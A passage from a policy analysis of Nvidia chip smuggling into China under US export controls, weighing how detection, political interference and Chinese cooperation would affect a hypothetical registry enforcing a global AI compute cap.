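The case lists include only schemes that somebody discovered, and discovery depends partly on politics. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), insiders said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had impeded investigations into Nvidia smuggling, and that department investigators had turned to the FBI. One source said cases had "died inside Commerce". If this is true, a shortage of prosecutions in some periods is a poor measure of how much smuggling took place, and Epoch AI's assumed detection rate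 reflects the priorities of particular officials as well as the skill of smugglers.

Export controls created much of the demand for smuggled chips. Gregory Allen testified to Congress that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when the United States tightened its rules. Industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. Smugglers reacted even faster in April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. More than $1 billion of smuggled chips reportedly reached China in the next three months.

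Most of those buyers seem to have wanted chips for ordinary business. Under a worldwide cap they could buy chips legally if they registered them, so the demand for unregistered chips should be much smaller. The remaining buyers would include people who intended to break the cap. They would probably pay more and be more careful than an appliance maker, and at 10^24 FLOP they would need only a few hundred chips.

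The number of cooperating governments might matter even more. Reporters found more than 70 distributors of smuggled Nvidia chips in China, where selling them is legal. If China joined the agreement, its police could close those businesses and its customs officers could share import records. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, so the two governments together could inspect about four-fifths of it. If China stayed out, the registry would have no verified holders for the chips there, which would amount to about 2 million H100 equivalents if they are 10 percent of the stock.

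No existing data show how far cooperation would reduce the number of missing chips. Even a hundredfold reduction from Epoch AI's median estimate would leave 6,600 H100 equivalents. Over 90 days, those chips could support 20 simultaneous training runs of 10^24 FLOP each or two of 10^25, but they would supply only a fifth of the compute for one run of 10^26.
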